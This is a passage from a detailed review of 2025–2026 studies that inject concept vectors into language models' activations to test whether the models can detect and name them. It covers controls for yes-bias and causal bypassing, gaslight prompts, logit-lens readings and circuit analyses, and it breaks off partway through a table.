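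There is better evidence that post-training matters. Some older models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, so Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share a base model with the released versions but were post-trained to minimise refusals. Some of these variants did better than the released models, so the usual post-training may hide an ability the model has.

Other helpful-only variants often reported thoughts when nothing had been injected. Lindsey therefore compared models by subtracting the false-positive rate from the success rate. For example, a model that correctly reports 30% of injections but also reports one in 30% of control trials scores zero. The variants of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku still had significantly more successes than false positives.

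None of the base models scored above zero, and they generally had fairly high false positive rates. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to bringing out introspective awareness. However, base models may still have the internal information but write a plausible answer for a fictional assistant instead of reporting on themselves.

The prompt can also greatly affect how often a model detects injections. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected injections 0.3% of the time by default, but 39.9% of the time after reading accurate information about how introspection in AI could work. Since Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, a low score may partly reflect the choice of prompt.

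### Possible mechanisms

Lindsey proposed the simplest mechanisms that could explain the results but did not test them. In Lindsey's view, the least surprising explanation is that models have several narrow mechanisms, some of which may have developed for tasks unrelated to introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later examined the circuits involved.

A model may hold a word in mind by marking it as worth attention, so that attention heads copy more information about it to later positions. This would be useful whenever a user tells a model to write about something. The model may tell thoughts from text by using different attention heads to retrieve each. Heads in early layers could retrieve the words of the sentence, while heads in later layers could retrieve the injected concept.

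To recognise a prefilled word, a model must compare the word with its earlier activations. An attention head could do this by matching a query that represents the word in the reply against a key that represents what the model had been about to say. The same comparison would also help the model notice unlikely words in ordinary text.

Detecting an injected thought is harder to explain than naming the concept afterwards, because steering makes models talk about the concept anyway. Lindsey suggests that an anomaly-detection mechanism compares the activations with what would be normal in that context. If the normal state were fixed, a single MLP layer could do this with a separate neuron for each direction in which the activations might deviate. But the normal state depends on the prompt, so the mechanism must be more sophisticated. It may also cover only some directions, which would explain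 why models detect some concepts more easily than others.

An anomaly detector could signal that something is unusual without indicating what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open-source models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept. Nobody had injected concepts into Claude during its training, so any such detector must have developed for another purpose, which Lindsey does not identify.

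## Whether models recognise an injected concept or are pushed into the answer

A model could correctly report an injected thought about bread without detecting the injection. The injection could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and the "bread" vector could then make it say "bread".

Lindsey's control with unrelated questions counted the model's answers, not their probabilities, so it could have missed a moderate push towards "yes". Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open-weight models, where they can measure how much an injection changes an answer's probability even if the answer stays the same.

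### Causal bypassing

To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and check whether the report changes too. They hope to find this chain of causes:

intervention → internal state → report

But they would see the same result if the intervention had two separate effects:

intervention → internal state

intervention → report

Injecting a concept could make a model report it accurately even if the resulting internal state did not cause the report. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It also affects experiments without injections. For example, training a model to take risks may also teach it that it is risk-seeking, and it might keep saying so even if its preference for risk disappeared.

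Morris and Plunkett propose choosing an intervention that could not plausibly lead to a correct report except through the state being reported. The "bread" vector is a bad choice for testing whether a model can tell what the thought is about, because it directly promotes the right word. It seems a better choice for testing whether the model can tell that there was an injection at all, because bread has nothing to do with being injected. When they wrote the post, Morris and Plunkett knew of no experiment other than Lindsey's that ruled out reports that bypass the state, and it did so only for this yes-or-no question. They later added that even the yes-or-no question may not avoid the problem, because injections might push a model towards "yes" in general, which would also bypass the state.

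### The same push on every question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for such a push in the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They gave the model a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", injected a concept at its tokens, and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. They recorded the difference between two logits:

d = logit("YES") − logit("NO")

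Without an injection, d was −3.96, and the strongest injection in the first layer raised it by 3.19. The same injection raised d by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the changes for the two kinds of question were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999) and differed by 0.01 logits on average. The shift towards "yes" was therefore not evidence that this model detected the injection.

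If the model must answer "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so the strongest injection raised it from 2% to 32% on the detection question. The injection pushed the model equally toward "yes" on the factual questions, but counting "yes" answers could have missed this, as in the earlier penguin example.

The name "yes-bias" does not fit all of these results. When Hahami and colleagues injected concepts at layer 8 or later, d fell slightly for both kinds of question, meaning that both sets of answers shifted away from "yes".

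### Fourteen open models

*Introspection or entropy?* (2026) repeats the comparison in 14 models from five families. Its introspection score is the change in d on the detection question minus the change on factual questions. The average score was 0.013 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16.

The scores behind this average vary widely between models. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored +4.14 and one with 32 billion scored −2.83, so the almost perfect match in Llama is not a general rule. The positive scores are weak evidence of introspection, because the negative scores show that something else can separate the two kinds of question by nearly as much.

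The post suggests that injections make a model less certain, which moves d towards zero from either side. The author tested this with questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?" In several models, injections pushed these answers towards "no", which a general push towards "yes" cannot explain. Other models did not fit the pattern, but the starting value of d predicted much of the change when the author compared individual questions instead of averages for each model.

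Another test used questions about a particular concept, for example "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" The injected vector was either the one for "oceans" or one for an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". A model that recognised the injected concept should move further towards "yes" when it matches the concept in the question. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference between matching and unrelated concepts.

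The post concludes that the disturbance first makes "yes" more likely, and the still-active vector then supplies the concept's name. This explanation fits many of the results, but a model that really detected a disturbance without knowing its content would also fail the test with mismatched concepts.

### Tasks that a push towards "yes" cannot solve

Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks in which a general preference for "yes" does not help. In one, they inject a concept at the tokens of one of ten sentences, and the model must give that sentence's number. They move the injection through all ten positions while keeping the sentences the same, so neither the wording nor a preference for certain numbers can raise the score.

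With an injection in layer 2, Llama chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In the other task, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These are the best results among many settings, but they are far too high to be due to chance.

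Both abilities disappeared when the injection was in later layers. Hahami and colleagues argue that too few layers then remain to turn the disturbance into an answer, and that later layers also gradually cancel it. The relative strength of the injection may also contribute. Their vectors all had the same length, but the residual stream usually grows with depth, so the same vector is a relatively smaller push in later layers.

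The model's answers depend on where the injection was and how strong it was, so they carry information about it, but the model may not need self-knowledge to give them. An injection so early in the model could act much like an odd word in the text, and the model could find the affected sentence as it would find any odd one out. After an injection in layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most towards the affected sentence, which is consistent with this explanation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) directly tests the comparison with altered text. A simpler control would be to ask which sentence is the most important. If the model chose the injected sentence again, it would probably be because the sentence stood out, not because the model knew of an injection.

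### Training a model to find the injection

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used both tasks on six Llama and Gemma models. With five sentences instead of ten, accuracy at the best settings was about 88% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama and 65% for the three-billion-parameter version, while the one-billion-parameter version did no better than chance (20%). Larger models were generally more accurate, though not in every comparison.

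The researchers then trained the Llama models on the ten-sentence task. In each example, they injected a concept into one sentence, at a random layer and strength, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. Averaged over all tested layers and strengths, accuracy on concepts left out of training rose from 9.6% to 60.6% in the smallest model, from 14.4% to 34.7% in the middle one and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the largest. Training on random vectors raised the smallest model's accuracy to only 14.9%, so the model did not simply learn to find any disturbance.

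The evidence that this ability transfers to another task is mixed. The smallest model's average accuracy at comparing strengths rose from 30.2% to 52.2% without any training on that task. The paper presents this as a gain of 22 percentage points, but always answering "1" would score 50%, so on average the training only removed a tendency to choose the wrong sentence. The ability did transfer, but only under certain conditions. At the best setting, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%.

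### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

The largest replication, by Lederman and Mahowald, supports the idea that models detect a disturbance and then guess its content. The researchers injected Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They ran 61,575 trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama, varying the layer and strength of the injection, and excluded garbled or irrelevant replies from the rates.

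Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials at its best layer, and Llama in 31.7%. Their highest rates of correct identification were 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but with only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, a false positive rate of a few percent could have gone unnoticed.

Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect more near misses, such as "rain" for "snow".

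The grading exaggerates this contrast. The grader, Claude 3 Haiku, had instructions to accept any answer close in meaning to the injected concept, so near misses counted as correct and the remaining wrong guesses were mainly unrelated words. However, the low identification rates are more convincing because they include these near misses.

"Apple" may partly be a default answer. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen to name a word without any injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. But Llama gave it only 0.01%, so a general preference for the word does not explain why Llama also guessed it so often.

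A failed replication on Llama conflicts with other results less than it seems to. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) reports no successes in 400 trials, where success required a coherent reply that both detected the injection and identified the concept. The trials used a compressed version of the model, only two concepts and an injection at layer 84. In Lederman and Mahowald's data, Llama identified the concept only 0.7% of the time at layer 80, which would give about three successes in 400 trials. The post also covers layers 70, 90 and 100, but not layer 30, where Lederman and Mahowald found the most detections.

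### Hands, cows and other models

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's control with unrelated questions and found little sign that injection generally pushes models towards "yes". One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" in 22.7% of injection trials, perhaps for the same reason that it kept guessing "apple".

They then tried questions that resembled the original prompt more closely. They told Qwen they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half of the trials. With an injection at layer 30, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. In another version, they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said "no" without an injection, but with one at the same layer and strength, it said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent replies.

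Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection is real because the detection question received more "yes" answers than any of the comparison questions. Comparing rates is risky here too, because Qwen may rate an injected thought as more plausible than a sensation of hands and so be closer to "yes" before any injection. The logits are better evidence. Injections mostly moved the model towards "no" on the unrelated questions, but on the detection question they raised "yes" inside the model even when it answered "no". Comparing against the logits for the cow question would be a stricter test, because that question shares the detection question's framing.

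In another control, Qwen and Llama were each shown a different model's conversation and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into that other model. The injection was still made in the model answering the question. At many injection layers, the answering model said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so the injection seems to push it towards "yes" on any question about injections.

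At some early layers, Qwen reported injections in itself far more often than in another model. However, the prompt about the other model was also much longer, and when Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, the reports became rare too. They had first taken the gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but lost confidence in that interpretation after this result. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

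### Supplying the word and stopping the injection early

If detection and identification rely on different processes, it should be possible to change one without the other. In the original prompt, the model replies "Ok" before the question. Lederman and Mahowald replaced that reply with the concept itself, for example "Bread." Without an injection, neither model reported a thought, so the strange reply alone did not produce detections. With an injection, detection and identification rates both rose, but identification rose more. In Qwen, the largest increase was 17.7 percentage points for identification and 11.4 for detection.

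They also stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began its answer, and detection hardly changed. With injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen named the concept much less often. Many of the correct answers at those layers therefore depended on the vector still pushing Qwen towards the word as it answered. With injections between layers 20 and 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen named the concept, so enough of the concept must have remained in the earlier activations for the model to name it.

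Both tests changed identification more than detection, perhaps because identification is harder and therefore more sensitive to any change. The effect of the layer is better evidence that detection and identification differ. Qwen detected injections most often at layer 30 but identified the injected concepts most often at layer 70. If both abilities depended on a single internal signal, the same layer should have been best for both. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found evidence of separate circuits.

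The timing of the answers supports the same conclusion. Qwen's wrong guesses usually appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words with injections at layer 20, and after 43 with injections at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model quickly gives a default answer such as "apple" unless the vector is strong enough to steer it towards the right word. They compare this with a theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people notice something real about their minds but make up the explanation.

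### Asking after the injection has ended

Kulveit and colleagues removed the vector before asking about it in all of their experiments. The lead author, Theia Pearson-Vogel, had introduced the method in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025). It relies on the fact that attention heads at later positions use stored information from earlier ones:

1. The researchers add a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processes the first message and a fixed, almost empty reply.
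2. They remove the vector and ask whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message.
3. They begin its reply with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

The text is the same with and without an injection, and the vector is no longer active when the model answers. Any difference in the answers must therefore come from what the model stored while it processed the first message.

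This method produced the rise in detection from 0.3% to 39.9% mentioned in the previous section. The plain prompt only described the experiment, while the informative one also explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Without an injection, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on average, so the model was not just responding to any disturbance.

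Vogel's results for individual concepts suggest that a general push towards "yes" explains only part of the effect. With the informative prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1%, an increase of about 5.0 in d. On unrelated questions, the average probability rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, an increase of about 1.6. For "bread", the corresponding increases were about 3.5 and 1.1. These figures are rough because the smallest probabilities are rounded.

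Accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 50%, which is chance, to 84% across the 24 prompts that Kulveit and colleagues tried. The best prompt asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and came with meaningless filler text. A model could answer that question because the concept is active, without recognising that it was injected. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had changed its weights worked about as well as the correct explanation. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the informative text made accuracy worse, because the model then claimed to detect an injection in 97% of the trials without one.

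### Reading the answer before the last layer

The low rate of "yes" answers with the plain prompt hides a stronger signal inside the model. Kulveit and colleagues found it with the logit lens, a method that treats the activation at an earlier layer as if it were the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W to the activation h at layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h at layer ℓ)

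Decoding the model's internal state at a given layer shows which word it would produce if it stopped at that layer. With an injection, "yes" began to appear around layer 48. Its probability approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed it.

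The logit lens alone does not show that the model knows about the injection and then hides it. Activations in earlier layers do not have to use the same format as the last layer's, so the words the lens produces can be misleading. Vogel also found a smaller rise in "yes" without any injection, and the last two layers suppressed that too. These layers may therefore suppress any "yes" to this question, whether it is right or wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage such claims, or that such claims are rare in the training text, but they did not test either explanation.

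### How far the two results conflict

Kulveit and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials, so a push towards the word "truth" would not by itself produce the right number.

Mutual information measures how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 with the informative one. With the informative prompt, it almost always recognised "programming" and "truth" but almost never "bread" or "cats". It also often chose "programming" or "truth" when a different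 concept had been injected.

This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection does not depend on the content, but the studies measured different things.

| | Lederman and Mahowald | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Concepts | 821 | 9 |
| Vector active during the answer | Yes, in most experiments | No |
| How the model identifies the concept | Names it freely | Chooses from a list |
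| Where researchers measure the choice | In the written answer | At layer 62 of 64, with the logit lens |
| Result | At most 13.9% correct | 1.05 of 3.17 bits |

Choosing from a list is easier than naming one concept among hundreds, and the logit lens can find information that never reaches the written answer. The results are therefore compatible if a model detects that something is unusual and traces of the concept in its earlier activations help it choose from a list. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such traces may persist without the model recognising them as the result of an injection. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model can report which concept they injected, not that it monitors its own states.

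Researchers still disagree about how closely detection and identification are related. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompts that improved one tended to improve the other (r = 0.68), which suggests a shared ability. But Kulveit and colleagues found no significant correlation in two larger models, and identification was best with a prompt for which detection was at chance. On balance, the evidence favours separate processes.

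A further control could test whether the model's choice from the list depends on being asked about an injection. Researchers could inject a concept, remove the vector and ask the model which of the nine words it likes best. If its answers revealed as much about the injected concept as when it is asked about an injection, the traces would be influencing the choice as a recently mentioned topic might. If the model chose the injected concept only when asked about an injection, the case for recognition would be much stronger.

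## Whether models monitor their own states or only notice something unusual

If a model does detect injections, and a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain its answers, it might have some way of monitoring its own internal states. Or it might detect only that something is odd, as it does with a misspelt word, and then give the answer that fits best. The second ability would be much less remarkable, because language models deal with odd input all the time.

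Singh and colleagues argue that the usual experiment, which compares trials with and without an injection, can't show whether a model monitors its own states or only notices something unusual. The statements "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are both true on every injection trial and both false on every control trial. A model that could judge only the second statement would therefore score as well as one that could judge the first, however many trials the researchers ran.

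### A prompt that imitates an injection

Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. They leave the activations unchanged and begin the prompt with nearly 20 lines of text telling the model, for example, that it is obsessed with olives and that everything revolves around them.

| Trial | "My activations were altered" | "My state is unusual" |
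|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | False | False |
| Injection | True | True |
| Gaslight prompt | False | True |

The experiment tested five models with 32 concepts, including "sushi" and "vagueness". In the two-way version, the model could only report an injected thought or deny one. In the three-way version, it could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

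| Model | Two-way version | Three-way version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Detected injections with very few false positives on ordinary prompts, but also reported injections on gaslight trials | Near chance, with too many answers of "injection" |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Same pattern | Mostly answered that nothing had happened |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Largely reproduced Lindsey's result | Did not reliably separate the two interventions |
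| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Few false positives and some detections | Guessed at random on both interventions |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Almost never reported an injection | Failed here too |

The details depended on the prompt's wording. With a second three-way prompt, the large Llama model attributed injections to the prompt about as often as it reported them correctly. But whenever a model reproduced Lindsey's result in the two-way version, it failed the three-way version.

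Singh and colleagues say that if two-way success counted as introspection, the large Llama model would be much better at it than Claude. The comparison is loose because Lindsey also required the model to name the concept.

The results are good evidence that the large Llama model's reports do not specifically track injections. They are harder to interpret for Qwen3, which mostly denied any intervention once it had three options. Those denials are failures to report an intervention, but they do not show that the model mistook one source for the other.

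The location of the injection may also matter. According to an earlier version of the paper, the large Llama model did best with injections in layer 2 of 80, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 did best about two-thirds of the way through. An injection that early may act much like a word in the prompt, which would make the two easy to confuse. The researchers also tried later layers but chose the setting that gave the most accurate detection, so they could have left out a later layer with fewer detections and a clearer contrast with the gaslight prompt.

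### What confusing the two sources shows

A natural reply is that prompts change internal states too. The vector for "olives" comes from a prompt about olives, so injecting it pushes the model towards a state that text can also produce. A model might then describe its state correctly without knowing what caused it. People are often in the same position, for example when they are right about feeling anxious but wrong about the reason.

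Singh and colleagues accept much of this. In the earlier version of their paper, they called the ability to tell the two sources apart a minimal requirement for second-order processing. In the current version, they write that a system that monitors its own states could represent their content without knowing their origin, and that a model could pass the test without monitoring anything, by recognising some signature that injections leave. The test therefore can't establish whether a model monitors itself. It supports the narrower conclusion that two-way success gives no reason to think a model's reports track tampering in particular.

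### Privileged access

A self-report shows privileged access if it depends on internal information that nobody could recover from the input text. Let t be the text, h(t) the model's activations on it, and y the correct answer. Writing I for mutual information, Singh and colleagues require

I(t; y) to be low, and I(h(t); y) to be high

Concept injection meets this requirement by design. If researchers inject a concept on half of the trials, the correct answer to whether a concept was injected carries one bit of information. None of that information can be inferred from the text, because the text is the same in both cases.

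Other tests of self-knowledge do not show that models have privileged access to their own states. In one, a model has to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. Some of these labels describe how strongly the model favours its stored knowledge over a false statement in the prompt, such as that the official language of Nykarleby, a Finnish town, is Spanish. With three balanced classes, guessing gives 33%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 47% for labels about the stored answer and 39% for labels about the prompt's answer. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the numbers that represent the names before the first layer, and it scored 49–50% and 51–54% respectively. The model did no better than this classifier, which never used its later activations, so its success is not evidence of such access.

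Privileged access is also not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model reads its own activations even when it judges whether a film review is positive, because every layer of a transformer takes activations as its input. Nobody would say the model is introspecting about its representation of the review. A model may likewise need no special process to produce a label that depends only on its activations, even though such a label looks special to an outside observer.

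### A rule that reports tampering

Singh and colleagues hold that introspection requires a second-order representation, meaning a representation of another of the model's own states. In their example of a mechanism that lacks one, injections make an activation longer, and a feature that responds to long activations directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The report would be sensitive to the model's own processing and often correct, but nothing in the mechanism has to represent the activation as an internal state.

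Researchers could test for such a rule by varying the length of activations, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose activations normally have a length of about 100 and the feature responds above 120. Adding a vector of length 80 at right angles gives √(100² + 80²), or about 128, so the model reports tampering. An unusual prompt that produces an activation of length 130 leads to a false report of tampering. The model misses an injection that points against the activation and shortens it to 60. If the reports follow length in all three cases, the model is tracking length rather than the intervention.

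Random vectors are much harder for models to detect than concept vectors of the same length, so length alone does not explain the published results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection relies on many directions rather than a single linear one, which excludes the simplest detection rule. But a more complicated detector could still lack a second-order representation of the model's own state.

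Singh and colleagues suggest further evidence that would support self-monitoring, though not conclusively. If a model has a representation of "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and other processes should use it, for example to make the model hedge its answers.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise without injection. This wider use makes the components look more like a monitor of the model's own states than a detector of anything unusual. But the researchers had fine-tuned their models to make such reports, which may have given the components a new role. They take no position on whether models have privileged access without that training.

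Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model whether anything had changed. The model gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, so the answer didn't reveal whether there had been an intervention. But its confidence in the answer tended to be lower after an intervention. Given one altered and one unaltered trial, choosing the less confident answer would identify the altered trial 64.7% of the time. The lower confidence could be the beginning of hedging, but any disruption to the model's computation might lower its confidence, even if the model doesn't represent the disruption.

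### Anomaly detection as a kind of introspection

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that anomaly detection and introspection are not mutually exclusive. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and the model does not simply translate the change into an answer.

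The researchers show the model ten labelled tokens and inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of that token or "none". They read the answer from the logits at the first output position, before the model has written any text it could use as a clue. The table gives averages over six sets of labels, such as digits in order or shuffled letters.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
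|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. The averages include some poor results, though. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama named a position in about 87% of trials without an injection.

Two controls make general oddness a less likely explanation. Accuracy stayed below 10% when the models were injected with random vectors of the same length, although a detector of any disturbance should have found them. Accuracy was also low when the concept's name appeared in the text instead of being injected. Neither control is decisive. Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength on concept vectors and kept the 300 concepts that worked best, which put the random vectors at a disadvantage. The text control used a single word in a list,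 which is much less strange than a prompt that declares an obsession.

The tampering rule meets the first two of Zou and colleagues' conditions, since it depends on an internal change and does not use the model's output. It fails the third if it turns the change directly into a sentence. Zou and colleagues found an intermediate step in their models, a group of attention heads that can block the report even when other heads still carry the change's location. Singh and colleagues could reply that an intermediate step need not represent anything as the model's own state. The two groups disagree more about how much of the models' behavior counts as self-monitoring than about the behavior itself.

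### Seen or thought

Psychologists call the ability to tell perception from imagination reality monitoring. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested this ability in six models that process both images and text. On each trial, the model received an image and had to name the main object it saw, say whether it detected an injected thought, and name that thought. In the main test, the image was plain grey, and the researchers added the vector for the injected thought only while the model was answering.

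Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of concept injections, compared with 9.3% of random vectors of the same relative strength, and it had no false positives in 151 trials without an injection. But it gave the exact name of the concept in 3.3% of trials. When asked instead for the first word that came to mind, with the injection still in place, it named the concept 8.7% of the time. So the model reacted to more than the strength of the injection, but asking about its thoughts did not help it name the concept. Concept vectors may simply disturb a model more than random ones, because they point in directions that the later layers use.

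Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, was the only model that clearly did better than this baseline. It named the injected thought exactly in 31.3% of trials, compared with 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. This comparison resembles the control proposed at the end of the previous section, although here the vector was still active during the answer. The result is among the best evidence that asking about an injection can elicit more than steering does.

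Gemma was much worse at assigning the concept to the right source. It never reported seeing the injected object when the vector was a tenth as long as the activation, but did so in 22.7% of trials when it was a fifth as long and in 51% when it was two-fifths as long. Showing a picture of another object reduced detection from 44.7% to 15.3%. With a reworded prompt and no intervention, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures. For an apple, it reported "temptation". These trials are the visual counterpart of Singh and colleagues' gaslight trials.

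The answers also depended on where the vector entered the model.

| Injection into Gemma | Relative length | Claims to see the concept | Reports an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based concept vector during the answer | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Image-based concept vector at the image tokens | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% |
| Random vector at the image tokens | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% |

The last two rows are expected if the model notices irregularity, because a meaningless disturbance of the image seems odd while a coherent one looks like an object. However, the random vector was four times as long, so its strength may explain part of the contrast.

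A model can have information about an injected concept without reporting it. Gemma stopped reporting injected thoughts correctly when the prompt asked about the injection before the image. The researchers then added a direction that separates states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no". With this change, Gemma detected the injection and named the concept in 38.7% of trials, without claiming to see it, and gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Pushing the model towards "yes" could not supply the right word, so the concept must already have been available. But with the original prompt, adding the same direction raised the false alarm rate to 83%.

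### Definitions of introspection

How much these experiments show depends on how introspection is defined. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose a "lightweight" account. As Zakharova describes it in *Missing the Subject*, a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who defend a similar view, add that the system need not represent these states as mental states. A model that registers an abnormal activation and answers accordingly might therefore be introspecting, if that activation counts as a mental state.

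*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes introspection as involving representations with explicitly mental content, so that one attends to a thought about bread and not just to bread. This is close to what Singh and colleagues ask for. Such representations need not involve consciousness. The post gives the hypothetical case of a person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses what is going on in their own mind but has no experience of looking inward. It leaves open whether this would be introspection.

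Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a different standard in 2025. According to Singh and colleagues, it requires a self-report to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The vision study allows a rough version of this test. Someone who asked the injected Qwen3-VL-8B once for the first word that came to mind would identify the concept 8.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the model's own report. Qwen3-VL-8B's naming of concepts therefore fails the standard, while Gemma's does well because its self-reports identify the concept much more often than the first-word method does.

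People do not always meet this standard either. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They explained their choice by quality, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that such explanations come from general beliefs about what causes behaviour, and that an observer would make much the same guess. They did not deny that people know what they are currently feeling or attending to. Their evidence is therefore a reason to distrust a model's account of why it said something, but not its report that something in its state has changed.

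Zakharova objects that the lightweight account describes self-monitoring, which is far more common than introspection. By its standard, a laptop that slows its processor when it overheats comes close to introspecting, unless one can explain why its temperature reading is not a mental state. Zakharova also argues that introspection needs a subject who persists through it, and that current models lack this continuity. Injection experiments could not answer this second objection, because it does not concern the accuracy of the models' reports.

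Another of Zakharova's objections is easier to test. Zakharova argues that a model, unlike a person introspecting, can be wrong about whose state it is reporting, because its judgements rest on public text that would support the same conclusion about another system. Concept injection avoids this problem with text, since the text is the same with and without the injection. Even so, models with an injected concept often made the error in Lederman and Mahowald's control, reporting an injection in a different model.

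## The circuits behind reports of an injection

A model's answers can't show by themselves whether it monitors its own state, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that researchers also need evidence from inside the model. Two studies from 2026 provide some. The researchers inject a concept, then use ablation and patching to disable or replace parts of the model and see which ones its report of the injection depends on.

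### Which concepts the model detects

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which has 62 layers. They used 500 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and ran 100 trials for each. In most experiments they injected the concept at layer 37 with a strength of 4, the setting at which the model most often both detected and named it.

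The model reported an injection in 38.2% of these trials on average, and never in trials without one. But the prompt numbers each trial, and the researchers measured false positives only for trials 1 to 10. They found that "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples, which were also the most common wrong guess among the models that Lederman and Mahowald tested.

Detection rates varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 concepts never. For example, it always detected "garlic" but never "silk" or "mirrors".

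### Tests for a single "yes" direction

Perhaps the model detects some concepts only because their vectors happen to point along a direction that makes it say "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues split the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They subtracted one group's average vector from the other's to get a direction d, then divided every concept vector into two parts:

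v = (part along d) + (remainder)

If only d mattered, replacing the d part of a well-detected concept with that of a poorly detected one should make it equally hard to detect, and swapping the remainders should not change detection. The table shows the detection rates.

| Change to the vector | Well-detected concepts | Poorly detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Part along d from the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
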